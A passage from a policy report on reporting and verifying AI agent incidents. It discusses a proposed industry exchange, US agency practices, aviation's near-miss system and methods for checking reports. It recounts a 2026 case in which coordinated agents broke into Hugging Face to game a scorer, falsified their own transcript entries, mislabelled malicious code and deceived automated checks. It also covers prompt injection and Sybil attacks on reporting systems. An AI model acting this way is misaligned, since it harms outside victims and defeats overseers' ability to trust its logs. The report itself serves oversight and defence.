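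SAFE members would have to preserve nine categories of evidence, including prompts, traces, tool calls, the agent's identity and permissions, and records of human approval. TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* (2026), a newsletter article, argues that an institution with such a list will overlook any incident that lacks the listed evidence. The worry is reasonable for small companies that keep few logs. SAFE could reduce it by accepting reports that lack some of the evidence.

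The next table applies the draft's timetable to an invented case in which a company discovers on Monday 16 November 2026 that its agent has copied customer records from a supplier's server. The dates assume that every deadline runs from discovery.

| Step | Deadline | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the affected organisation | As soon as possible | 16 November, if possible |
| Notify customers whose data was exposed | 72 hours | 19 November |
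| Send SAFE a confidential report | Four business days | 20 November |
| Publish preliminary findings | 30 days | 16 December |
| Give an update on the repair | 90 days | 14 February 2027 |

The draft makes the publication deadline "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, which gives a cautious legal department plenty of room to delay. If the deadlines run from discovery, they also don't shorten the time an event goes unnoticed.

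The timetable suits a breach better than a near miss. When a clerk refuses a false payment, there are no exposed customers to notify, so the confidential report is the only early step that clearly makes sense. Even that report may fall outside SAFE's scope. The agent in the invoice case obeyed a stranger's email, but it did not enter anyone's system or disclose anything, so the event does not closely resemble any of the three main categories. The final version should specify which near misses count. A simple rule would include any event in which an agent attempted a harmful action and something stopped it.

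Participation is a larger problem. The alliance has more than 120 members, including Microsoft, Dell and the French AI developer Mistral, but Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI are not members. Those four companies disclosed the 30 or so accounts in Parnes's count. SAFE might still hear about their agents from members that use them, but those members could not supply the developers' internal records.

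SAFE still appears to be a proposal in late 2026. The Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, listed it as a current request for comments in early September. In October, Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, said the Linux Foundation was vetting hundreds more companies that wanted to join the alliance.

### The US government's practices

In the US agencies' approach, by contrast, developers contact the people affected and then the government. Under NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), an organisation sets criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses in advance, and opens a channel for outsiders to report what its agents have done to them.

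The last three of the ten practices deal with reporting. As the National Law Review summarises them, the organisation notifies everyone whose systems its agents compromised, including systems used only to reach another target, and gives their response teams timelines and transcripts. After meeting its legal duties, it can voluntarily send details of incidents and near misses to specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. These voluntary reports should describe and explain the agent's unsanctioned actions, because other developers would learn little from an account of the compromised system alone. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that organisations should share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

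Parnes objects that the guidance is for the companies that run the agents and leaves out the organisations the agents harm. About half of the accounts he counts involve an outside party. His list includes Hugging Face, Australia's Medicare portal and US State Department forms, and none of the affected organisations was training or evaluating an advanced agent at the time.

Parnes is partly right. The practices do help victims, because they include notifying them and receiving their reports, but they offer little guidance on what an organisation should do once it has been notified. Parnes points out that developers are told to revoke only the credentials under their own control, so the victim has to find and cancel any access the agent obtained in the victim's systems. He also notes that the guidance covers monitoring of the model, the surrounding software, the host machine and the network,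 but not of identity systems, whose records of the account or token behind each action are often the victim's best evidence.

The choice of advisers may help explain the gap. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that members of a NIST task group gave feedback on the document. MeriTalk describes that group as a forum for organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents. NIST plans to form a wider community on AI incident management and to study what information people need to share, so later guidance may serve victims better.

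Parnes advises companies to write notification terms into their contracts with agent vendors. These terms help customers, but a bystander has no contract with the developer whose agent broke in. For bystanders, the inbound channel is probably the most useful part of the guidance, as long as developers advertise it and someone reads the messages.

### Two narrower channels

MITRE, the US non-profit behind the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, launched AI Incident Sharing in 2024. Anyone can submit an incident online. MITRE knows who the reporter is, but anonymises the data before passing it to a group of trusted contributors. The form has 53 fields, which is a lot to fill in for someone whose agent did no damage.

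The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Meta joined in 2024, so all four of the large developers outside SAFE's alliance already have somewhere to compare notes. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop, lists what its exchange covers:

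- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards;
- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as advanced hacking.

Near misses don't fit neatly into the Frontier Model Forum's list. An agent's failed attempt to break out of a test might reveal a dangerous capability or a weak safeguard, but the Forum has no category for the attempt itself. The Forum acknowledges in an issue brief (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) that events below the threshold for formal reporting may still matter for safety.

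The Forum plays no part in mandatory reporting. It warns in its slides against information-sharing schemes that inadvertently trigger a legal duty to report, and against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. The Forum is an industry body whose members would benefit from lighter rules, but the first warning is still sensible, because a company that fears legal consequences from talking informally with a rival will avoid doing so. The drawback of a forum for developers is that it leaves out the victims and most of the companies that use agents.

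CISA has promoted voluntary sharing since at least January 2025, when it and its partners published a playbook on how AI developers and users can share information about cybersecurity incidents.

### How aviation gets pilots to report

SAFE's backers cite NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as their model. In *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes how he once used it. Another radio call drowned out part of an air traffic controller's instruction to stay out of restricted airspace, and he thought he had permission to enter. He briefly flew through a corner of it. Nothing happened, but the same mix of unclear wording and overlapping calls could have caused a collision on another day.

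The system works in four steps:

1. The pilot sends the report to NASA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots, does not receive it, and NASA has no power to punish anyone.
2. NASA removes the identifying details. It returns the strip with the pilot's name as proof of filing and keeps no copy.
3. NASA adds the de-identified report to a database that anyone can search, and publishes lessons in a bulletin called CALLBACK.
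4. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, the pilot shows the proof of filing and the FAA waives the penalty.

The protection has limits. The pilot must file within ten days, and the violation must have been inadvertent. TinyFish lists crimes, accidents, deliberate violations and repeat offenders as exclusions. The FAA can still record that the pilot broke a rule, even though it imposes no fine or suspension.

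Pilots and other aviation workers have filed more than a million reports with the system, according to TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity*, which also says that nobody has ever exposed a reporter's identity. The system began in 1976, so that is an average of at least 20,000 reports a year.

SAFE's backers describe this model slightly wrongly. The Linux Foundation calls it a system for analysing and responding to flight accidents, but its protection excludes accidents. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, compares the software around an agent to a flight recorder. Flight recorders store aircraft data, mainly for accident investigators, whereas a report to NASA is a written account from a person who was there.

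Because of this difference, a SAFE member would risk more by reporting than a pilot does. A pilot's report is a page or two with the name removed, while a SAFE member would preserve prompts, traces and credentials that could prove in detail that the company had been careless. SAFE therefore relies on voluntary disclosure, as a near-miss system does, but it involves the kind of evidence gathered in an accident investigation and lacks the protection that persuades pilots to come forward.

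The table compares the channels on what matters most to someone deciding whether to report.

| Channel | Who receives the report | Near misses | What protects the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | NASA, which is not the regulator | The main purpose | Name removed, penalty waived within limits |
| SAFE (draft) | The exchange, which alliance members would run | Some | Confidentiality, but no safe harbour |
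| US agencies' practices | Affected parties, then NIST and the NSA | Yes, voluntarily | Guidance is silent on legal privilege |
| MITRE AI Incident Sharing | MITRE | No separate type of report | Other contributors see anonymised data |
| Frontier Model Forum | Other members | No category of their own | Closed channel |

### Which features carry over to AI

Aviation is an unusually successful example. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim compared it with nuclear power, pesticides, medicines, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They looked for design choices that could work for AI in the United States. Their study leaves out attacks by outsiders, so its lessons apply more directly to agents that misbehave than to hijacked agents.

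The clearest lesson is to separate learning from punishment. One system can in theory do both, but Wei and Heim found that such systems are rare because the two goals call for opposite designs. Few people will send a voluntary report straight to an agency that can fine them. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems, such as a confidential one for industry employees and another that lets citizens prompt an audit.

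This lesson applies well to AI agents, but SAFE follows it only in part. Its stated aim is learning, but a member that files a confidential report in the first week may have to publish findings within 30 days, which an airline pilot never has to do. Early publication may be worth the loss of confidentiality when a breach has outside victims, but for a near miss SAFE would do better to publish only the lesson, without naming the company.

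The case for an independent recipient also applies to AI agents. TinyFish complains that SAFE reports would go to the alliance itself. The draft provides for independent governance that no single vendor controls, but this is weaker than independence from all the members. Accascina notes that governments and standards bodies may join only as "non-controlling observers" and that no international public institution has any role. He warns that organisations close to the leading AI markets would shape the definitions around their own concerns before anyone else could take part. In the United States, NIST would be a natural recipient because it writes standards and does not regulate AI companies. Foreign companies might hesitate to report their failures to a US government body, particularly if the NSA also receives the reports.

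Wei and Heim's third lesson is to accept reports from many kinds of people. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes, with separate ones for pilots, flight attendants, technicians and others. One study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft estimated that reports of 91% of them reached the FAA's systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten other systems contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that the FAA had also received from elsewhere. Information about pesticides is even more scattered, with reports coming from farm workers, poison control centres, doctors and state governments.

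As with pesticides, the evidence is split among several parties, here the developer, the customer, the tool provider and the victim. SAFE's drafters want to include most of these groups. But its member companies would decide whether to report, whereas a pilot can report without asking the airline. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, which Carnegie Mellon University presented at a NIST workshop in 2026, suggests a de-identified channel for engineers and whistleblowers. That would be closer to aviation's system than a channel for companies is. It would also need rules on trade secrets, since an engineer who attaches a log may be breaking an employment contract.

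De-identification protects the largest AI developers less well than it protects pilots. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but Parnes notes that only a handful of companies build the leading models. Anyone in the industry might guess which company had tested a particular agent on a particular date. A confidential system may work better for the tens of thousands of companies that use agents, because they are harder to identify. They also see what happens in normal use. Parnes urges them to publish their near misses, because no one else has a record of how agents behave inside their systems.

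The last difference is how likely a violation is to be discovered without a report. Flores points out that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray even if the pilot reports nothing. A pilot who files a report is therefore protected from a penalty that might well have come. A company whose agent tried and failed to leave its test environment may reasonably expect that nobody will ever know, so a penalty waiver gives it little reason to report. Regular outside audits could find unreported near misses, which would make the waiver much more attractive.

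Near misses are hard to collect, even for an organisation with strong authority over its staff. CNA's *Maximizing Mishap Prevention Through Effective Near Miss Reporting* (2025) describes the US Department of Defense as still looking for ways to improve its near-miss reporting.

### Does SAFE need a safe harbour?

A safe harbour is a legal promise that nobody will use a good-faith report to punish the person or company that made it. SAFE does not offer one. The draft states that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and TinyFish concludes that a victim's lawyer can demand in court the same records that a company preserves to help others learn.

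Nvidia's representatives answer that security companies already share threat information without waiting for perfect legal protection. Julien Soriano, a deputy head of security at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. Weatherford was more cautious in Prague two months later. He pointed to the number of participants but admitted that a company will always ask whether sharing is in its own interest.

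Companies have the strongest reason to report attacks. When a bank warns other banks about a malicious email, it is describing a criminal's conduct, and the other banks may later send it warnings in return. The same should hold for a poisoned web page that hijacks agents. But reporting that your own agent broke into another company is closer to a confession. Even for attacks, sharing has relied on law as well as goodwill. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave companies some protection from lawsuits when they shared technical signs of an attack.

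Enthusiasm for joining is also weak evidence that members will report. Soriano spoke a week after the draft appeared, before any member had to disclose anything embarrassing.

However, companies sometimes disclose incidents without a safe harbour. In roughly half of the accounts in Parnes's count, the incident did not reach an outside party, so no victim could have forced the developer to disclose it, yet the developer still did. These reports came in the four months after a very public scandal, when staying silent was also risky, so they do not show that the same companies will keep reporting once attention moves on.

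The safe-harbour objection is therefore sound for near misses and overstated for incidents that have victims. A company whose agent has harmed someone should not escape liability by reporting it, and Flores doubts that lawmakers would offer AI developers such protection after the disclosures of 2026. A narrow safe harbour would be easier to defend. It could cover only near misses that the company reports within, say, ten days of discovery, and exclude deliberate violations and failures that the company had already reported but not repaired. Victims could still obtain the original logs if harm came to light later. The safe harbour would protect the report and the company's analysis of its own mistakes, which the company would otherwise have no reason to write down.

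The alliance could not create such protection alone. Members could promise not to use one another's reports in lawsuits or sales pitches, but that promise would not bind a regulator or an outside victim. The FAA can waive its own penalties, but a company with an agent in several countries may answer to data protection authorities, consumer agencies, customers and courts, and each would have to agree to the protection.

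Until then, a company still has selfish reasons to report. It may learn that others have seen the same fault and already know how to fix it. If the fault is in a model or tool it bought, a cluster of reports puts more pressure on the supplier than one complaint. These benefits depend on the exchange sending something useful back. Accascina makes a similar point about pilots, who report because they expect the knowledge to make flying safer for them too.

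### Why counts of reports are not incident rates

A successful exchange would soon have numbers, and people would want to rank companies by them. That would be a mistake. The number of reports depends on how many near misses occur, what share of them someone notices, and what share of those someone reports. In this invented example, only the last row would be public:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
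| Agent tasks in a year | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Near misses | 100 | 400 |
| Share noticed | 80% | 20% |
| Share of those reported | 50% | 10% |
| Reports | 40 | 8 |

Company A appears to be five times as dangerous as Company B, although B's agents have four times as many near misses. Ranking companies by their reports would punish A for good monitoring and honesty, and A would probably respond by reporting less. Trends over time mislead in the same way, because reports may double when the exchange doubles its membership, even if the agents haven't changed.

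The number of near misses reported for AI agents is not a reliable guide to how many serious incidents have happened or will happen. *Prevalence of Adverse Events*, from the US patient-safety organisation ECRI, repeats an estimate that every serious event comes with 29 minor injuries and 300 near misses. Those figures go back to a study of industrial accidents in the 1930s, and nobody has shown that agents follow the same pattern.

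Comparing overlapping sources is a better way to estimate how many near misses go unrecorded. Suppose developers record 60 near misses in a month, outside systems record 40, and 20 appear on both lists. Developers recorded half of the events on the outside list. If they also recorded half of all near misses, the true total is about 120. The two lists together contain 80 different events, so about 40 went unrecorded. This method assumes that the lists are independent, but a dramatic event is more likely to appear on both, which makes the estimate too low. Matching the reports also requires common identifiers or enough detail, which heavy de-identification removes.

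A company can estimate the true rate of near misses by reviewing a random sample of tasks. Finding three in 10,000 tasks suggests a rate of 3 in 10,000, although chance variation means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 9 in 10,000. Reviewers will miss any near misses they do not recognise, but the estimate does not depend on who chose to file a report.

Voluntary reports are useful mainly for revealing that a problem exists. ECRI notes that near misses are so common in healthcare that reporting well below 100% can still expose systemic faults. If each occurrence of a fault has an independent 10% chance of being reported, a fault that occurs 50 times has a 99.5% chance of being reported at least once (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). A fault that occurs five times has only a 41% chance. An exchange will therefore tend to receive reports of common faults first, and a rare fault may stay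 unreported until it has done real damage.

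## How can a report be checked?

Anyone who receives reports, whether an exchange such as SAFE, a developer or a public database, has to separate accurate reports from mistaken or invented ones. To check a report, the recipient confirms the source, preserves the evidence, compares the agent's log with logs from other systems, replays the run, gives each claim a confidence level, and merges reports of the same event. A routine near miss may justify only the first three steps.

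The best public example is the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, because outsiders examined OpenAI's own records of it. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation.

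### Confirming the source and preserving the evidence

To confirm a source, the recipient contacts the reporter through an address found independently of the report and asks whether the reporter saw the logs or heard about the event from someone else. A digital signature links a file to whoever holds a particular secret key, but the signed statement may still be false. Agreement between several accounts means little unless different people control them. In the UK tests, for instance, an agent invented people to vouch for its code. If the reporter is anonymous, the recipient has to rely more on the evidence.

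The evidence then needs protection from later changes. A hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file, and changing one letter of the file produces a different hash. If the reporter sends the hash of a log on Monday, the recipient can check on Friday whether the log has changed since then, but not whether it was accurate on Monday.

A tamper-evident log extends this idea to a record that keeps growing. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so if someone alters entry 50, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 51. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash from entry 50 onwards. To make this detectable, the company can regularly send the latest hash to another organisation. Pustozerova and colleagues say that researchers have explored some ways to make agents' logs tamper-resistant, but that storing less data while keeping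 this protection needs more work.

Timestamps matter because readers often need the order of events to work out what caused what. OpenAI's transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues looked for moments when an agent read a clock, then estimated the times in between. If an agent saw 10:00 at entry 100 and 10:30 at entry 160, they would place entry 130 at 10:15. The estimates are wrong when one action takes much longer than the rest, so they tested the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. They still found one case of apparent log tampering that seemed to come before the agents had set up the message board. They think the transcript was out of order, the estimated time was wrong, or the event wasn't tampering.

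In a commentary for SC Media, Rune Kvist-Dattani and Rajiv Dattani, who founded the AI insurance and standards company AIUC, advise companies to save the web pages and files their agents encounter, because a page containing a prompt injection may change or vanish before anyone investigates. Companies should save the version the agent received, since a website can show different content to different visitors.

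### Comparing the agent's log with other logs

Parnes advises companies to treat an agent's account of its actions as a claim to be checked, and to keep the logs of the systems it uses where the agent can't access them. An investigator should check each action in the agent's log against those outside logs to find actions that failed or never happened, and check each outside entry against the agent's log to find actions missing from it.

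The second comparison changed the Hugging Face investigation. Wijk and colleagues began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. In 100 random messages from the board, they found 15 about the attack, but at first they could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the board.

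With the fuller set, the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them. They linked six more to a particular agent and could not trace the last one. They concluded that the agents in their set produced "well over 95%" of the board's activity. This sample alone does not quite support that claim, because one miss in 100 is consistent with a true share of about 95%.

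The investigators learned that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts only after receiving the fuller set of transcripts. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained a tool call whose recorded command or result was false. In one, a command that should have printed one word appeared to print another. In another, a command should have created a file, but no file existed afterwards. An investigator who read only the transcript could easily miss the second case, but one who also checked the machine would notice it. All the examples were small, obvious experiments, and the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

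### Why written reasoning is also a claim

An agent's written reasoning can be very informative. OpenAI says its models are "highly explicit" when they reason about trying to deceive the automated grader. Wijk and colleagues searched for agents that planned to falsify their written reasoning and found none.

An agent's honest reasoning can still be wrong. The agents spent days trying to fool a scorer that they believed would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained by cheating. Their reasoning explained their behaviour, but OpenAI was not running such a check, so an investigator who took the reasoning literally would have described a safeguard that didn't exist.

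An agent may also write one thing in its reasoning and tell people another. One agent submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository and labelled it temporary network diagnostics. Reasoning can also be badly biased, as Mythos 5's was in the UK tests.

Investigators can test an agent's claim by looking for a record that could contradict it. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent asked the others whether it should email a stranger. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first wrote in its reasoning that it would not send the email. That reasoning is evidence of the agent's decision, but an investigator would need the email service's log to confirm that it sent nothing.

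The same caution applies to AI systems that help investigate. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol agents read most of them, and the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An agent that summarised the case of the mislabelled code did not make clear that the label was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it was misleading them.

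### Replaying the run

A replay gives the same agent the same task in the same conditions. If the behaviour happens again, the investigator knows it is possible and can study it. If it doesn't, what the investigator can conclude depends on how many times they tried.

If a behaviour appears in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of missing it in *n* independent replays is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the chance of missing it must be no more than 5%, which requires at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) replays. In AISI's July tests, agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. At that rate, the formula gives 35.03, so an investigator needs 36 replays.

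By the same calculation, a few clean replays prove little. If the behaviour doesn't appear in 30 replays, its rate could plausibly be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%, at the 95% level. An agent that misbehaves at that rate would produce no misbehaviour in about one of every 20 sets of 30 replays. Since 9.5% is higher than the original 8.2%, 30 clean replays can't show that a repair has made any difference.

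The 8.2% also combines seven models that behaved very differently. The next table treats the rate for each model as exact.

| Case | Rate | Replays for a 95% chance of seeing it once | Chance that 30 replays all miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (9 of 43 runs) | 20.9% | 13 | 0.1% |
| All seven models (10 of 122) | 8.2% | 36 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (1 of 35) | 2.9% | 104 | 42% |
| A rare fault | 1% | 299 | 74% |

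An investigator who used the combined rate would run almost three times as many replays of Mythos 5 as necessary and far too few of GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates are also uncertain. Ten cases in 122 runs are consistent with a true rate between about 4% and 15%, and at 4% the investigator would need 74 replays.

The arithmetic rests on three assumptions:

- **The chance is the same every time.** A developer may change the model behind a product without changing the product's name, and the replays then measure the new model. If someone has removed the hidden instructions from a web page, the agent no longer faces the attack, and clean replays say nothing about whether it would resist.
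- **The replays are independent.** AISI's original runs were not. A replay has to start from a clean copy of the environment, or each run may affect the next.
- **The investigator always recognises the behaviour.** If a monitor catches only 80% of cases, the 8.2% rate looks like 6.6%, and the number of replays rises from 36 to 45.

Some runs cannot be repeated. About 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face used an internal research model, which OpenAI deactivated and encrypted afterwards. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable response to a model that had just broken into another company, but it meant that nobody could test an explanation of the model's behaviour by changing one condition and running it again. A faithful replay would also need hundreds of agents and their message board, because much of what each agent did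 was a response to the others.

### What outsiders could check at OpenAI

OpenAI and a team from METR and Redwood published separate reports on 26 August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives their lengths as 37 and 91 pages. Both groups had far more evidence than the public, but not the same evidence.

| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
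| Period | May to late July | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all transcripts from 7 July on |
| Records | Network and security logs, training and evaluation runs, files from an outside account the agents had used | About 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files from the main board |
| People | Its own staff, with the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers | Three investigators on site for six days, who spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers |
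| Direct access to OpenAI's systems | Yes | No, but they could request data |
| Control over publication | Its own report, and the right to remove any non-public information from the other | Could state whether important material had been removed |

Hugging Face had a third set of records, from the systems under attack, which provided the strongest link between the agents and the break-in. According to OpenAI, its staff found Hugging Face credentials on 20 July among files they had preserved from an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to its own incident. It had also seen the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account during its investigation. Each company had collected its evidence before the two compared it, so the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

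The two August reports agree on the main events. The internal research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol did a smaller part. The agents communicated through a channel OpenAI had not intended, and tasks that were impossible to solve properly pushed them towards cheating. Both reports describe frequent attempts to deceive automated checks and few signs of attempts to deceive people.

This agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate investigations would be. OpenAI supplied the outsiders' data and used their work in its own report. The outsiders did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their task did not include checking its claims.

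Their accounts differ on three points, the first of which is the agents' motive. Fortune (2026) reported in July, based on Hugging Face's own investigation, that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI's report likewise describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, since many could already produce the expected answer but thought the scorer would reject it. Both motives may have been present, because different agents joined at different times. The motive affects the remedy, because hiding the answers would do little to stop agents that already have them.

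The accounts also differ on altered logs. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but none affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI may mean a different set of logs, or only attempts to change entries after the event, which the outside researchers also never saw succeed. Neither report settles the matter, which is important for any company that relies on such logs.

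The third difference is in the share of tasks described as impossible or unsolved. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the test's creators that 30–40% of tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. These figures measure different things. But if at least 30% of tasks were impossible to solve as intended, some correct answers must have come from an unintended method, because models had correctly answered 78% of the tasks at least once. OpenAI adds that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among the 198, so the link between unsolved tasks and misbehaviour looks strong under either estimate.

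### What remained unverifiable

OpenAI said the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign that they weren't, but most transcripts lacked some activity. Recent entries disappeared when an agent's software environment reset, and some transcripts ended early. The investigators estimated they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board. An earlier board was lost on 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the affected server. OpenAI copied the later board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator rights that probably allowed them to edit it. Wijk and colleagues thought significant changes were unlikely but could not rule them out.

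The outsiders' terms excluded some of the most important questions, including how OpenAI investigated and what repairs it planned, so the public has only OpenAI's account of these. OpenAI discloses that on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, its responders linked suspicious activity to the same kind of evaluation and to an improvised message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI admits that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

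According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had called for a much broader investigation, including into whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the causes. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI's review found that some forms of cheating increased during training, but Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the behaviour arose.

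The investigators also disclosed that METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. METR depends on good relations with developers, and the investigators admit that not wanting to discourage future invitations affected some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their conclusions. One reader, commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blames OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wants outsiders to have the same kind of access as the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an accident. That would be a clear improvement for serious cases, since a company should not choose which dates an investigator may examine. The investigators still learned a great deal through voluntary access, which OpenAI extended twice after they pointed out gaps.

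### Confidence levels and duplicates

The recipient, like the reporter, should rate each claim separately. The four levels below are a suggestion, with examples from the Hugging Face case.

| Level | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Records that different organisations kept match | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face |
| Well supported | An outsider has checked a nearly complete record | About 1,200 agents used the main board |
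| Single source | One party's statement or unchecked record | On-call staff saw no need to stop the run on 27 June |
| Unresolved | Accounts conflict or evidence is missing | Whether false entries reached the logs that graders use |

The figure of 700 attackers is slightly less reliable than the 1,200, because it depends on what an AI classifier counted as joining in. Changing the definition can change such numbers a great deal. A strict classifier found that about 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier, looser definitions gave around 50%.

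The recipient merges duplicate reports last because it needs verified details to recognise them. Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July and OpenAI's internal alert on 19 July looked unrelated until the credentials matched. Server names, account names, credential identifiers and overlapping times are better evidence of a match than similar wording. The recipient can compare hashes of the credentials so that neither side has to reveal them. It should keep the original reports and link them under one event, since each may contain facts the others lack.

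The recipient should also count independent sources. METR, Redwood and LessWrong all host the same investigation, so these count as one source.

Merging reports of separate incidents also causes errors. In May, other OpenAI agents used Hugging Face credentials that someone had left exposed online. OpenAI says this came from an unrelated research task and that it has no evidence of a connection to the July attack. A program that merged every report mentioning OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face credentials would combine the two incidents and hide that similar behaviour had occurred before July.

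### Attacks on the reporting system

Someone who understands how reports are checked can try to defeat the checks. Pustozerova and colleagues discuss several such attacks and suggest defences, but they report no tests of those defences.

A compromised agent may alter its logs, or an attacker may design an attack that leaves nothing reportable in them. The proposed defence is to keep logs in tamper-resistant storage outside the agent's control. The Hugging Face case was an unplanned partial test of this. Agents often edited the log files within their reach, but OpenAI recorded the transcripts separately, and Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had changed a past entry in them. Separate recording did not stop agents from feeding false results into new entries. Hashes would not have exposed these results, because they only reveal changes made after an entry is recorded. Such false results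 can only be detected by comparing the entries with the systems the agent touched.

False reports could damage a competitor, or waste investigators' time if an attacker used an agent to write thousands of them. The best defence is to ask for evidence that the sender can't easily invent, such as a request identifier that the developer can find in its own records. The message tracing at OpenAI shows that such matching can work on genuine data, but it didn't test the method against forgers. Because zero data retention leaves nothing to match, a recipient should mark an unmatched report as unconfirmed, not false.

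A report, whether genuine or false, can also contain a prompt injection aimed at an agent that reads reports for the recipient. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that attackers could make such agents disclose information or hide it in other reports. A sensible precaution is to give the reading agent no access to other companies' reports and no way to send anything out.

An attacker might provoke a report to expose a company's secrets. The proposed defence is to disclose much less than the logs contain. OpenAI and the outside investigators used a version of this. OpenAI let the investigators publish 30 verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning, and the investigators included others as labelled paraphrases. They also stated on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers could then judge the gaps without seeing the secrets.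 This worked for one cooperative company, but it has not been tested against an attacker who deliberately provokes a report.

Publishing only totals protects secrets further, but it allows a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many people. Suppose a database publishes the total loss in any category with at least five reports. A competitor who knows that only one company has reported in a category submits four fake reports of $1,000 each. The database then publishes a total of $254,000, and the competitor subtracts $4,000 to learn that the company lost $250,000.

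Confirming who sent each report would make this attack harder, but it conflicts with anonymous reporting unless a trusted body knows the names and keeps them secret. Pustozerova and colleagues also mention differential privacy, an established method that adds random noise to published figures so that no single report changes them much. It works better for counts than for financial losses. Adding or subtracting a few barely affects a count of 500 reports, but hiding one $250,000 loss in a total of $254,000 requires so much noise that the total becomes useless. Noise also would not stop the competitor from submitting the four fake reports, which would still distort the database's figures.

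## What would a shared map of dangerous tools and prompts contain?

A danger map would be a shared, searchable collection of tools, prompts and attack patterns known to cause harm, with the evidence for each. A verified report describes one event, but a company choosing a tool for its agents wants to know about every event that involved that tool. With the map, it could look up one entry instead of reading every report.

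### From many reports to one entry

In September 2025, researchers found what they believed was the first malicious MCP server in public use. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting the two. The malicious server, postmark-mcp, copied a genuine project of the same name that lets agents send email through the service Postmark (The Hacker News, 2025).

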